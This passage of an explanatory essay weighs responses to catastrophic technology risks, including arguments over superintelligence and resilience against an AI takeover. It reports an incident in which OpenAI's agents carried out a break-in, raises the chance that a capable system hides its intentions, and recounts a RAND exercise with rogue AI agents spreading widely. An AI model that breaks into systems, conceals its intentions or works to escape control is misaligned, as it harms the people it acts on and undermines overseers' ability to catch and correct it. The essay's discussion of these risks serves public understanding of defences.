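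Bostrom considers stronger global government and preventive policing, including surveillance of nearly everyone, as ways to stop an invention from destroying civilisation. Critics reply that nobody knows whether such an invention is possible, and that a government with those powers could itself cause a catastrophe, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. Better defences might make some inventions less destructive. A virus that could end a civilisation with no protection might do much less damage where buildings have clean air and essential workers have good respirators.

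Yudkowsky's objection concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He argues that developers must get its goals right on the first critical attempt, because nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence to learn from the mistake. If that happened, Bernardi and colleagues' cycle would stop after the first step.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence does not automatically give a system power, and that people can limit what AI systems have access to. Developers would also probably see dangerous behaviour in weaker systems first. The July break-in partly supports this reply, because OpenAI's agents showed dangerous behaviour before they were capable of causing a catastrophe. But OpenAI missed earlier signs of it, and a more capable system might hide its intentions.

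Resilience could still make a takeover harder. A hostile AI system would probably need computers, money and people's help, so secure networks and payment checks that hinder ordinary criminals would hinder it too. These defences would have to be in place early. In the second half of RAND's exercise, rogue agents had spread so far that participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.
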